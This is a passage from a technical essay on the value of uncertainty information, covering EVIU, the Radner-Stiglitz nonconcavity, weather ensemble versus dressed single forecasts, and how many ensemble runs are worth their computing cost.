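The same reasoning gives the range of model error rates in which flags can change a decision. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.7/0.1, or 7, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or one third. The range is therefore 1.6% to 25% for the shop and 0.014% to 0.3% for the broker. If the model improved to one error in 500 answers (0.2%) and the estimate kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the broker could use the flags, which are worthless to it today.

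### When a single best guess is enough

The expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) measures something different. It is the saving from taking account of uncertainty that the user already knows about, compared with acting as if the best guess were certain to be right. Max Henrion introduced it in a 1982 thesis, and it is the subject of Morgan and Henrion's *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* (1990). The formula is

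EVIU = E[cost(a₀, x)] − min over a of E[cost(a, x)]

where a₀ is the action that would be best if x were certain to equal the best guess.

Henrion's *Catching a plane example and EVIU* is about how long before a flight to leave home. The best guess is that the journey takes 80 minutes. Someone who ignores the uncertainty leaves 80 minutes before departure and has about a 50% chance of missing the plane. The best time to leave is around 110 minutes before departure, because missing a flight is much worse than waiting at the gate.

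The best guess for any single answer is that it's right, so ignoring uncertainty means reviewing nothing. That policy is correct for the quiz app and for a shop that knows only the 5% error rate, so EVIU is zero for both. For the broker, EVIU is $98 an answer, all of it from knowing that 5% of answers are wrong and none from the flags. The broker can learn the error rate by checking a few hundred answers once, whereas the estimate costs money on every query.

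The broker should review every answer, which costs $2 an answer, rather than rely on the flags, which would bring the expense to about $30. The flags would save money only compared with reviewing nothing, which costs $100 an answer.

If one action is best for every possible x, EVIU and the value of information are both zero, as they are for the quiz app. But EVIU can also be zero when the best action depends heavily on x. Suppose the user has to choose a number a, and the expense is the squared difference between a and x. If m is the mean of x, the average expense is

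E[(a − x)²] = (a − m)² + variance of x

If a user's loss is the square of the difference between their choice and an unknown quantity x, the best choice is the mean of x, however large the variance. A user who already has the mean doesn't need the spread. If the loss is proportional to the size of the miss and is the same in both directions, the median is enough. If the loss is u per unit when the choice is too low and v per unit when it is too high, the best choice is the number that x stays below with probability u/(u + v). Unless u and v are equal, finding that number takes more than the median.

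Suppose an electricity supplier buys power a day ahead and its demand forecast is always 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). The forecast errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 MWh on half of days and 20 MWh on the other half. If the supplier's cost is the squared error, it should buy 100 MWh every day, and an ensemble that only identifies the uncertain days would not change that decision. If instead each MWh it is short costs $90 and each surplus MWh costs $10, it should buy 106 MWh on the predictable days and 126 MWh on the uncertain ones. Without knowing which kind of day is coming, it should buy about 117 MWh every day, at an average cost of about $280. Knowing would reduce that cost to $219, so the ensemble would be worth about $61 a day.

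Even when the loss is squared error, information that changes the mean is valuable, and its value is the average squared change in the mean. MUCM's *Discussion*, part of a toolkit for analysing uncertainty in computer models, notes that the common practice of ranking inputs by how much variance they explain is a special case of ranking them by the value of information. An ensemble can therefore benefit a user who never looks at its spread, if its average is a more accurate forecast than a single run.

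### Why a slightly better estimate may be worth nothing

In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. The theorem, as stated in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), assumes a finite number of possible states of the world and of possible signals. The probability of each signal in each state must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. The user's best action must also change continuously with the amount of information, and with no information, it must be the same for every signal.

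A small increase in θ then does two things. It leads the user to adjust the action slightly, but that action was already the best available, so a slight adjustment gains almost nothing. It also changes the probabilities of the signals. Write u(a₀, x) for the payoff from the original action a₀ in state x, p(x) for the probability of that state, and q(s | x) for the probability of signal s in it. The effect of the changed probabilities on the average payoff is

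sum over x of p(x) u(a₀, x) × [sum over s of dq(s | x)/dθ]

The probabilities of the signals always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero, and the bracket is zero in every state. The value of information therefore starts out flat. If it rises later, each additional unit must be worth more than the last over some range. According to Chade and Schlee, this means that nobody buys information in small quantities, and that demand drops suddenly to zero as the price rises.

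The flags show a similar pattern. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 10% and raises the hit rate, starting at 10%, where the flags are no better than chance. It also adds a fourth user, for whom an error costs $40.

| Hit rate | Shop ($20) | Fourth user ($40) | Broker ($2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $0 | $0.19 | $0 |
| 40% | $0.17 | $0.57 | $0 |
| 70% | $0.44 | $1.14 | $0 |
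| 99% | $0.70 | $1.69 | $0.71 |
| 100% | $0.71 | $1.71 | $1.71 |

For the shop, improving the hit rate is worth nothing until it passes 21%, after which each percentage point is worth 0.9 cents. For the broker, the threshold is 98.3%, and each point above it is worth about a dollar. When an error costs $40, reviewing everything costs the same as reviewing nothing, so even a slight improvement on chance is enough to favour one over the other. In this case the theorem's assumption about the best action fails, and the first percentage point is worth as much as any other.

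De Lara and Gossner distinguish three cases with an insurance example in which a customer learns that the probability of a loss is slightly higher or lower than expected, by an amount ε. If the customer was firmly against buying insurance, the news is worth nothing for small ε. If the customer was undecided, it is worth an amount proportional to ε. If the customer already has insurance and can adjust the amount of cover, it is worth an amount proportional to ε², so halving ε reduces its value to a quarter.

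Economists have disagreed about how often the theorem applies. Chade and Schlee extend it to infinitely many states and signals, but they also give counterexamples. In one, the signal occasionally reveals the truth and otherwise leaves the user almost as uncertain as before. Increasing θ makes the revelation more likely, so the signal's value rises as soon as θ increases from zero. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the information. If the average change in the user's beliefs becomes negligible relative to θ as θ approaches zero, the marginal value at zero is zero for every user.

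The unit of measurement also matters. A deployer buys extra runs, so the natural unit is the number of observations. Chade and Schlee point out that several earlier models used this unit with normally distributed errors and found that the first observations do have value. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) also measures information by sample size, for a choice between two actions, and finds that its marginal value starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. In that model, the smallest purchase worth making costs, on average, more than 2.5% of what is at stake. The two results are compatible because they apply to different users. De Lara and Gossner calculate that with this kind of observation, the initial marginal value is zero for someone confident in one action, positive for someone who can adjust the action gradually, and infinite for someone undecided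 between two actions.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that a small amount of information has zero value because the signal is badly chosen. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and lets the user pick the most useful signal of each size. The first unit then always has positive value, and no later unit is worth more than the one before, because a user allowed half as much information can get the full signal half the time. For the shop, flags with a 15% hit rate on every answer are worth nothing, but the original flags on a random tenth of answers would save 4.4 cents per answer, averaged over all answers, for about a tenth of the computing. A deployer without enough computing for a good estimate on every query is better off running good estimates on some queries than poor ones on all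 of them.

### More than two actions

Most deployers have options besides sending an answer unchecked or paying for a full review. Suppose a second model can check an answer for $0.30 and correct 60% of errors. If the chance of an error is q and an error costs L, sending the answer unchecked costs qL on average, the automated check costs $0.30 + 0.4qL, and a full review costs $2. Sending is cheapest when qL is below $0.50, the automated check when it is between $0.50 and $4.25, and a full review when it is above $4.25. With this third option, the original flags change a decision whenever an error costs between $1.86 and $247, compared with $7.43 to $116 when there were only two.

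The estimate becomes less valuable for some users. Without flags, the shop can now run the automated check on everything at an average cost of $0.70. With flags, its best policy is unchanged and still costs $0.56, so the estimate is worth 14 cents, down from 44.

An extra action can even make an estimate worthless. De Lara and Gossner describe a choice in which one action yields 3 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another yields 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second, and a cautious one yields 2 in both. Suppose a user considers the states equally likely and can get a signal that moves the probability of the second state to 40% or 60%. With only the first two actions, the signal raises the average payoff from 1.5 to 1.65. When the cautious action is also available, it is the best choice at any probability between about 33% and 80%, so the user should take it whichever signal arrives,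 and the signal has no value.

With several actions to choose from, the value of better information can also start to rise faster more than once. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* shows that, for someone who keeps processing information before acting, this happens each time the processing reaches a point where some signal would lead to a different action.

The flags can also be useful to the customs broker when more actions are available. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the remaining errors, independently of the others, instead of correcting every error as in the original example. The broker should then pay for two reviews of every answer, flagged or not. After two reviews, the remaining risk averages $1 an answer, too little to justify a third $2 review of everything. But the risk is $5.38 for a flagged answer and $0.34 for an unflagged one. Reviewing only the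 flagged answers a third time saves the broker about 37 cents per answer, averaged over all answers, which is close to what the estimate was worth to the shop in the original example.

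## Did weather ensembles earn their computing cost?

In most published comparisons, an ensemble is more valuable to users than a single forecast on a finer grid for forecasts about three or more days ahead. Results for the first two days are mixed. Many of the comparisons overstate the benefit of the extra runs because they treat the single forecast as only a yes or no, when its past errors could be used to turn it into a probability with almost no extra computing.

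### One fine forecast or fourteen coarse ones

The American weather service began daily ensemble forecasts on 7 December 1992 without using more computing. Until then, its forecasting centre, now called the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), had run one ten-day global forecast a day on the finest grid its computer could handle. Tracton and Kalnay (1993), in *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center*, report that the centre's Cray supercomputer was nearly saturated, so the centre could add runs only by using a coarser grid for some of them.

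The fine model had a resolution of T126, which corresponds to a grid spacing of 105 km, and the coarse one T62, which corresponds to 210 km. Such models describe the atmosphere as a sum of waves, and the number is how many of the shortest waves fit around the globe. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of grid points and requires time steps about half as long, so the computation increases roughly eightfold. Tracton and Kalnay put the factor at about nine. Labels with extra letters refer to other kinds of grid, so ECMWF's TL159 corresponds to 120 km and its TL255 to 80 km.

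Before changing anything, Tracton and Kalnay tested how much the fine grid contributed late in the forecast by running 39 consecutive forecasts that switched from T126 to the coarser T62 after day 5. For the average pattern over days 6 to 10, the switched forecasts were practically as accurate as the originals, and the two correlated at more than 0.98. Forecasts that used T62 from the start were slightly worse. A fine grid mainly improves forecasts of smaller weather systems, which become unpredictable sooner than large ones.

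The centre therefore stopped using T126 after day 6 of the forecast. Each day at T126 took as much computing as nine days at T62, so cutting four days freed enough for 36 days at T62, which covered most of the 41 extra days in the new schedule. The centre now made five runs a day, each reaching 12 days ahead, and combined them with runs from the previous two days that covered the same period. This gave forecasters 14 forecasts for the next ten days instead of one.

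The average of the 14 forecasts was about as accurate as the latest high-resolution forecast, so the ensemble didn't help anyone who wanted only a best guess. Tracton and Kalnay expected most of the benefit to come from information about uncertainty.

NCEP's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* tests that expectation with the cost-loss model. It compares one T126 forecast with 14 ensemble members at T62 and says the two took comparable computing. The ensemble may have used more, because 14 complete new runs would take about 1.6 times as much computing as the single forecast. Both predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about 5.5 km up. NCEP divided the usual range of heights at each place into ten equally likely bands, and the event is that the height falls in a given band.

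One day ahead, most users gained more from the ensemble than from the single forecast. The exceptions were users whose loss was about two to five times the cost of protection (cost-loss ratios of 0.2 to 0.5). From three days ahead, every user gained more from the ensemble. It was also useful at ratios where the single forecast was worth no more than the base rate.

The exceptions make sense because, at short range, a yes-or-no forecast from an accurate model probably suits people who want to act at moderate probabilities, and a finer grid helps them more than a choice of thresholds. A raisin producer, by contrast, needs to act on a small risk of rain, which a single forecast cannot express. With a 14-member ensemble, the producer would act if even one member predicted rain.

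However, the 500 hPa height is an easy test for a coarse model because it varies smoothly over long distances, so a 210 km grid can represent it well. Rain is harder for a coarse grid to represent, and unlike the 500 hPa height, it causes financial losses.

### Rain over Europe and the northern hemisphere

Richardson plots the relative value of forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours. They cover the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001/02. A single forecast, the control run of ECMWF's ensemble, had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.6. Its value peaked at a ratio near 0.3, where it delivered about 40% of the saving from perfect forecasts. The ensemble was worth more at every ratio and helped a much wider range of users. The real users whose ratios Richardson collected were all at or below 0.125, so none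 of them would have gained anything from the single forecast.

Much of this advantage depends on each user acting at their own probability threshold. A weather service that ran the ensemble but published only "rain" or "no rain" would lose much of it.

The control run uses the same grid as the other members, so the full ensemble took 51 times as much computing as the control run alone. The curves show what the other 50 runs added, but not what the same computing could have achieved on a finer grid.

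Palmer and Richardson compare the ensemble with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which uses a finer grid, for more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. Four and six days ahead, the ensemble was again more valuable at every cost-loss ratio, and the high-resolution forecast had no value for users with low or high ratios. This is better evidence for ensembles than the comparison with the control run, because the finer grid did not make up for the missing probabilities. But they still scored the high-resolution forecast as a yes or no.

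### Giving a single forecast its own probabilities

A centre's past errors can give a single forecast a probability as well as a range. Suppose past forecasts were too high by μ on average, their errors had a standard deviation of σ, and the errors followed a normal distribution. A forecast of f then implies

P(x > T) = 1 − Φ((T − f + μ)/σ)

where x is the actual value, T is the threshold that defines the event and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Meteorologists call this dressing the forecast.

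The single forecast was two degrees above freezing on both of the grower's evenings. If such forecasts have no bias and σ is two degrees, dressing gives a 16% chance of frost each time, whereas the raw ensemble gave 6% on the first evening and 39% on the second. A grower who covers the crop when the chance of frost exceeds 20% would leave it uncovered on both evenings if they used the dressed forecast, although the ensemble justified covering it on the second.

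Comparing an ensemble with a yes/no forecast overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the measured gain includes everything dressing could have supplied as well as the benefit of this day-to-day variation.

NCEP accepts that dressing would make its T126 forecast more valuable, but argues that dressing could not help every user. Its example is a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event after a "yes" forecast. In NCEP's view, dressing makes no difference to this user, who from day 3 onwards gains more from the ensemble than from the T126 forecast. The ensemble's advantage must then come from its ability to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones.

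This reply works only if every "yes" receives the same probability, as it would if the dressing used only the band in which the forecast fell. The formula above uses the forecast value itself. With σ at two degrees and no bias, a forecast of −0.2 degrees implies a 54% chance of frost and one of −5 degrees implies 99%, yet both count as "yes". Suppose frost follows 80% of all "yes" forecasts and a user has a ratio of 0.8. The yes/no forecast is worth nothing to this user, because protecting after a "yes" costs as much on average as doing nothing. With the dressed forecast, the user could save money by protecting only when the predicted temperature was below about −1.7 degrees.

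For the same reason, the case of NCEP's user is weak evidence for the ensemble. A yes/no forecast has a relative value of zero at that user's ratio, so any forecast with positive value will beat it.

*Benefits of increased resolution in the ECMWF ensemble system* (Buizza, Richardson and Palmer, 2002) tests the objection directly. It applies the dressing method from *The skill of ensemble prediction systems* (Atger, 1999) to a single run on an 80 km grid, then compares the result with 51 ensemble members on the same grid for the 500 hPa height in 39 winter cases.

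Buizza and colleagues report their results inconsistently. The dressed run beat the uncorrected ensemble for the first two or three days according to the results section, but up to day 5 according to the conclusions. The team then removed the ensemble's average error too, since dressing had already done this for the single run. After this correction, the dressed run was ahead on day 2, and on day 3 for users with low cost-loss ratios, according to the results section. According to the conclusions, the corrected ensemble was ahead at every range. Either way, the ensemble was clearly better later in the forecast.

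Buizza and colleagues calculated the error statistics from the same 39 cases because they had no independent ones for the new model. This makes any corrected forecast look better than it should, especially the dressed single run, whose entire uncertainty estimate depends on those statistics. In practice, the dressed run would probably do somewhat worse.

The best method in the study combined both kinds of information. It centres a normal distribution on the ensemble average, corrected for bias, and sets its variance to

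σ_f² = σ_m² × s² / (average of s²)

Here σ_m² is the variance of past errors in the ensemble average, and s² is the variance among today's members. Past errors determine how wide the distribution is on average, and the spread of the day's ensemble makes it wider or narrower. This combination beat all the others at every forecast range. The improvement over the bias-corrected ensemble was largest late in the forecast and for users with low ratios, who depend on small probabilities that 51 members can estimate only roughly.

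Buizza and colleagues point out that such formulas suit only one quantity at one place, such as tomorrow's temperature in London. An ensemble can also provide the probability of a combination of conditions, such as calm seas along every stage of a ship's route, because each member is a complete and consistent forecast. A company can feed each member into its own model of something like electricity demand to get a range of outcomes.

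Other evidence on dressed forecasts supports the same conclusion but is limited. Palmer and Richardson write that the ensemble is still better than a dressed high-resolution forecast in the medium range, but give no figures. *On the Ability of Ensembles to Distinguish Between Forecasts With Small and Large Uncertainty* cites work by Olivier Talagrand in which full probabilities from a single control run separated cases less well than an uncorrected ensemble did. *The NCEP Global Ensemble Forecasting System* calls the performance of such probabilities "markedly inferior", based partly on a personal communication from Talagrand, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

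A fully fair test would dress the single forecast and give it as much computing as the ensemble. If halving the grid spacing takes eight times the computing, 51 runs at 80 km need about as much as one run at 22 km. Buizza and colleagues dressed a single run at 80 km, and even ECMWF's best single forecast at the time used a 40 km grid. NCEP gave the single forecast and the ensemble roughly equal computing but did not dress the single forecast.

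For forecasts up to two or three days ahead, a dressed forecast is a strong candidate for b, the alternative that uses less computing, in the test of net benefit. It came close to or beat the ensemble with about a fiftieth of the computing. A user deciding a week ahead has more reason to use the extra computing an ensemble requires, though the gain is smaller than the value curves for yes/no forecasts suggest.

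### More members or a finer grid?

A centre that runs an ensemble has to divide its computing between more members and a finer grid. In *Impact of Ensemble Size and Horizontal Resolution*, Ma compared two versions of NCEP's ensemble that used the same amount of computing, using forecasts from December 2009 and January 2010. One had 70 members at T126 resolution, and the other had 20 at the finer T190 resolution. The finer grid helped more at short range, and the additional members helped more at long range.

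Raynaud and Bouttier (2017), in *The impact of horizontal resolution and ensemble size for convective-scale probabilistic forecasts*, found the same pattern in a French model with a much finer grid. They started with 12 members at 2.5 km and tried either raising the number of members to 34 or refining the grid to 1.3 km. Baran and Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, compared ECMWF wind forecasts for 8,726 weather stations and instead concluded that resolution matters more than ensemble size.

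| Test | More members | Finer grid | Computing for the finer option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | 70 at T126 | 20 at T190 | About the same | Finer grid at short range, members at long range |
| Raynaud and Bouttier | 34 at 2.5 km | 12 at 1.3 km | At least 1.3 times as much | Finer grid at very short range, members later |
| Baran and Lakatos | 100 at 36 km | 50 at 9 km | About 20 times as much | Finer grid |

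The fourth column largely explains the disagreement. Baran and Lakatos estimate that one run at 9 km takes about as much computing as 40 runs at 36 km, because the finer grid has 16 times as many points and needs time steps of 450 seconds instead of 1,200. ECMWF could therefore have run about 2,000 coarse members with the computing it used for the 50 fine ones, so a win over 100 coarse members is little evidence about how best to use a fixed amount of computing. The 150-member combination was not always better than the 50 fine members alone, so a centre that already runs those 50 may gain nothing by adding coarse ones.

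In the French test, refining the grid took more computing than adding members. Counting only grid points, 12 members at 1.3 km take about 3.7 times as much computing as the original ensemble, while 34 members at 2.5 km take 2.8 times as much. The additional members still improved forecasts more at longer ranges. Raynaud and Bouttier recommend enlarging the ensemble first.

Forecasters also found ways to enlarge an ensemble without new runs. They can count the outcomes at neighbouring grid points as extra members, which improved rain forecasts, especially from small ensembles. They can also reuse earlier runs, as the Americans did in 1992. Three successive 12-member ensembles, combined into one of 36, did about as well as a new 34-member ensemble and sometimes better. Comparing 34 new members with only 12 therefore overstates the benefit of the additional runs.

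Statistical correction also reduces the differences between ensemble designs. Baran and Lakatos fitted a distribution to each ensemble using its past errors, much as Buizza and colleagues did. All the corrected forecasts beat the raw ones, and the gap between the fine and coarse ensembles shrank considerably. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which Leutbecher and Ben Bouallègue mixed members at different resolutions under a limit on computing. Mixtures worked best for temperature near the ground, while a single resolution worked best about 1.5 km up. When Baran and others later corrected those forecasts statistically, the differences became much smaller. A centre without such a correction should probably introduce one before it adds members or increases resolution.

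Using several models can also help. Buizza and colleagues combined five existing forecasts from the European, British and German centres, on grids of 60 to 120 km. Up to day 5, the five had a better Brier skill score than ECMWF's older ensemble of 51 members at 120 km and were worth more to users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25. They were worth less to users with lower ratios, because five members are too few to distinguish a 3% risk from a 10% one. ECMWF's newer 80 km ensemble was worth more than the five forecasts to all the users examined.

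The newer ensemble dates from November 2000, when ECMWF refined the grid from 120 to 80 km and kept 51 members. Buizza and colleagues measured the improvement by how much earlier a forecast of the same quality became available. In summer, five-day forecasts from the single control run gained about 5 hours, while the ensemble's five-day probabilities gained about 12. Users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.02 gained about a day or more from forecast day 4 onwards. The probabilities improved two to three times as much as one would expect from the improvement in the control run.

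So refining the grid can also improve an uncertainty estimate. The finer ensemble's advantage remained after Buizza and colleagues corrected both ensembles for bias and average spread, so they conclude that it was better at distinguishing predictable days from unpredictable ones. They also mention a possible explanation from Toth and others, which is that small-scale detail in a long forecast is usually in the wrong place, so it can harm a single run but makes an ensemble's range of outcomes more realistic.

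ECMWF went much further on 27 June 2023, when it moved its ensemble from an 18 km grid to the 9 km grid that its single forecast already used. It also planned to merge the single forecast with the ensemble's control run. *Focus on ensembles* (Rabier, 2023) explains that the centre had run a fine single forecast alongside a coarser ensemble since 1992 because ensembles took so much computing. Even on the 18 km grid, the ensemble took roughly six times as much computing as the single forecast for each day ahead, assuming that one 9 km run takes eight times as much as one 18 km run.

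ECMWF's *Model upgrade increases skill and unifies medium-range resolutions* (2023) reports that most ensemble scores for surface weather improved by 2% to 6%. Errors in the position of tropical cyclones fell by up to 10%, and errors in their central pressure fell by about 20%. ECMWF attributes the largest gains to the upgrade's finer grid, though the upgrade also changed how the model treats snow and uses satellite observations.

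By the same rule, the finer grid multiplied the ensemble's computing by about eight. Averaged over all weather, the gain of 2% to 6% seems small for that much computing, but the average gives little weight to the rare storms in which decisions have the most at stake. ECMWF's decision to run the ensemble on its best grid shows that it judged the ensemble worth the computing, but it does not estimate the monetary value of the gains.

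In the same upgrade, ECMWF favoured more members over a finer grid for its forecasts of up to 46 days. It raised the number of members from 51 to 101, on a coarse 36 km grid, and began running the forecasts every day instead of twice a week. Both choices fit Ma's finding that a finer grid helps more at short range and additional members help more at long range.

### An AI ensemble against a single AI forecast

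Machine-learning models have revived the comparison between single forecasts and ensembles. One of them, Aardvark Weather, turns raw measurements from satellites, ships, balloons and ground stations directly into a single forecast. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) converted it into an ensemble in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*. They added random noise to the part that estimates the current state of the atmosphere, and used Monte Carlo dropout in the part that moves that state forward in time. Seven noisy starting states with seven dropout runs each gave 49 members. Retraining the model for this purpose took less than two days, using one multi-GPU machine at a time.

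Almeida and colleagues used 337 forecasts from 2018 to test how well the ensemble and the original Aardvark, which gives a single forecast, predicted values in the top or bottom tenth of the local climate for six variables, including temperature, wind and pressure. One day ahead, Aardvark had positive value for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for those with ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. Ten days ahead, the users who benefited most obtained 32% of the saving from perfect forecasts with the ensemble and 7% with Aardvark.

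The error of the ensemble average was 11% lower than Aardvark's, averaged over all variables and ranges. Almeida and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging the members, but part of it could come from a better model, because only the ensemble had the additional training. They do not report the accuracy of a single run of the retrained model, so the separate contributions of training and averaging are unknown.

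The results for West Africa suggest that accuracy explains only a small part of the gap in value. At about 60 weather stations there, the ensemble average predicted temperature no more accurately than Aardvark at most ranges. Yet for unusually warm days, the ensemble's peak value was 0.37 one day ahead and 0.29 five days ahead, compared with 0.06 and 0.03 for Aardvark. At the Pacific stations, the ensemble average was less accurate than Aardvark for temperature on days 2 to 4, but the ensemble still had more value. The samples are small, but the probabilities clearly added value where the average forecast was no more accurate.

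However, those probabilities could have come from dressing. Almeida and colleagues, like NCEP, scored the single forecast only as a yes or no. This particularly handicaps Aardvark, whose long-range forecasts *HealDA* (2026) describes as visibly smoothed. A model trained to keep its average error small tends to predict near-normal weather when the outcome is uncertain, so it seldom predicts an extreme. But it may still predict slightly warmer weather than usual when a hot day has become more likely.

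As a rough calculation, suppose forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed, and the event's base rate and the user's cost-loss ratio are both 10%. Suppose also that a yes/no forecast has a value of 0.07, like Aardvark's at day 10, and that the user instead acts whenever the dressed forecast implies at least a 10% chance of the event. The value then rises to about 0.14 if the original forecast was not smoothed at all, and to about 0.46 if it was fully smoothed, meaning that it always equalled the average outcome given the model's input data. The ensemble's value of 0.32 is between the two, so the experiment does not show whether 49 runs would beat one dressed run ten days ahead.

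The additional runs helped with wind forecasts at weather stations only at short lead times. One day ahead, the ensemble had a peak value of 0.34 for unusually windy days, against 0.23 for Aardvark. From day 7, neither forecast had any value for such days.

The new ensemble also remains well behind ECMWF's conventional one. Almeida and colleagues compare the two using a score that averages the Brier score over all possible thresholds. The AI ensemble's score was 71% worse one day ahead and 9% to 17% worse ten days ahead. They attribute part of the difference to Aardvark's coarse grid and limited observations, which more runs of the same model cannot improve.

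## How many runs are worth paying for?

For most users of weather forecasts, the first 50 or so runs provide nearly all the benefit of extra runs. Users who need to act on small risks of rare events can gain from several hundred. AI weather models can produce that many with much less computing, but extra runs cannot correct a model's faults.

### The effect of ensemble size

Suppose that a model would predict frost in a share q of its runs if a centre could run it without limit. The centre makes M runs, and a share p of them predicts frost. If the runs are independent, p equals q on average and has a variance of q(1 − q)/M. When q is 30%, p typically misses it by 14 percentage points with 10 runs and by 6 with 50. This sampling error adds to the expected Brier score:

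B(M) = B(∞) + (average of q(1 − q)) / M

Now suppose that q is perfectly calibrated, so that frost follows on a share q of occasions. The real outcome x then varies around q just as a single run does. So the average of (q − x)², which is B(∞), also equals the average of q(1 − q), and

B(M) = (1 + 1/M) × B(∞)

*On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) derives this formula by combining two equations from *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems* (Richardson, 2001). A single run, read as a yes-or-no forecast, has twice the Brier score of an unlimited ensemble. The score is 10% worse than the unlimited ensemble's with ten members and 2% worse with 50. Adding the Mth run improves the score by B(∞)/(M(M − 1)), so the 51st run helps only about a twenty-third as much as the 11th.

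If S is the Brier skill score of an unlimited ensemble, the skill of M members is

S − (1 − S)/M

In Richardson's idealised example, S is 1/7. Six members then have no skill at all, although each comes from a perfect forecasting system.

| Members | Skill from the raw count | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.029 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.089 |
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
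| 200 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Unlimited | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The last column shows what a simple relabelling can do. A small ensemble exaggerates, because by luck its members agree with one another too often. Its probabilities should therefore move towards the base rate o, and the best straight-line correction is

corrected probability = o + w(p − o), where w = M / (M + (1 − S)/S)

In this example w is M/(M + 6), and the corrected skill is w × S. The 40 runs that take the ensemble from 10 members to 50 add 0.069 to the skill without the correction, but only 0.038 with it.

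Real ensembles follow the formula closely, at least for winds and temperatures well above the ground. *Ensemble size* (Leutbecher, 2017) ran ECMWF's model with 200 members for each day from June to August 2016, on a coarser grid than usual. It measured forecast quality by averaging the Brier score over all thresholds, which gives a score that obeys the same formula. The score was 2% worse than the estimated limit with 50 members and 0.5% worse with 200. *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, also by Leutbecher, calculates that by this measure, going from 50 to 100 members would improve forecasts by 1%, while cutting from 50 to 20 would make them 3% worse.

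A centre can also estimate the gain from a larger ensemble before paying for it. Ferro and colleagues show that if m members are already available, the expected improvement in the Brier score from having M is

(M − m) / (M(m − 1)) × (average of p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of the m members that predict the event. The formula needs at least two members. The forecasts don't have to be calibrated, but the members must be interchangeable, so that a new one would resemble the old ones. If p(1 − p) averages 0.05 in a ten-member ensemble, adding forty members would lower the Brier score by about 0.0044. Leutbecher recommends that researchers make similar adjustments, which let them test model changes with two to eight members and still predict fairly well how a 50-member ensemble would respond.

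### Small risks and rare events

A ten-member ensemble cannot give a probability between 0 and 10%. This matters to the raisin producer, whose threshold is 3%. If the true chance of rain is 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten members predicts it. That chance falls to 8% with 50 members and 0.6% with 100.

Relabelling helps only partly, because ten members can still give just eleven different forecasts. The next table shows relative value for an event with a base rate of 5% and a limiting skill of 1/7, one of the cases Richardson examined. It assumes that the true probability varies from day to day according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, and that each user acts when the number of members predicting the event reaches the threshold that is best for that user.

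| Cost-loss ratio | 10 members | 50 | 100 | 200 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Ten members have no value for the user with a ratio of 0.01. Even when none of the ten predicts the event, its real chance is 1.9%, so this user should protect every time. Treating "0 out of 10" as no risk would give a relative value of −0.67, which is much worse than ignoring the forecast.

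Richardson's results follow the same pattern. For events with a base rate of 1% and users concentrated at low ratios, ensembles of several hundred members could bring further benefits. The Brier skill score does not reflect this, since it changes little beyond 30 to 50 members. Events that are harder to predict also need more members, because the term (1 − S)/M in the formula for skill matters more when S is small.

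Leutbecher found a similar difference in a simulation with normally distributed forecasts. Estimates of the 98th percentile were 7% worse with 50 members than with an unlimited number, and 2% worse with 200. An electricity supplier should buy the amount at that percentile if each unit of shortage costs 49 times as much as a unit of surplus. Craig (2023) reports on 100,000 runs of a highly simplified model of flowing, condensing water. Once the ensemble was large enough, the sampling error fell with the square root of the number of members, so halving the error took four times as many members. Rare values needed larger ensembles.

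Relative value can make the users in the table look more different than they are. Going from 50 to 200 members raises it by 0.10 for the user with a ratio of 0.01 and by only 0.02 for the user with a ratio of 0.05. But if both risk losing $1,000, the first user has less to save, and the extra 150 runs save that user 92 cents per decision and the second $1.07. If protection costs the same for both instead, the first user gains more, because that user has five times as much at stake.

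### Where to stop

A weather run serves everyone in its area at once, whereas a sampled answer from a language model usually serves one customer. A weather centre can therefore add up the savings of all its users before deciding how many runs to make. For users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios, the avoidable expense is half the Brier score times the loss L. With N users and a price of c per run, the part of the total expense that depends on M is

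N × L × B(∞) / (2M) + c × M

The first term is what users lose because the ensemble is finite, and the second is the computing bill. Their sum is smallest when

M = √(N × L × B(∞) / (2c))

Suppose 1,000 users each risk $1,000 and B(∞) is 0.2. If a run costs $40, the centre should make 50 runs, for $2,000. If the price falls a hundredfold, to 40 cents, it should make only ten times as many runs, 500, and the total bill falls to $200. In the example with a 5% base rate, users with ratios of 0.01 to 0.05 lose three to four times as much from a small ensemble as the average over all ratios. If all users had ratios that low, the best number of runs would be nearly twice as large.

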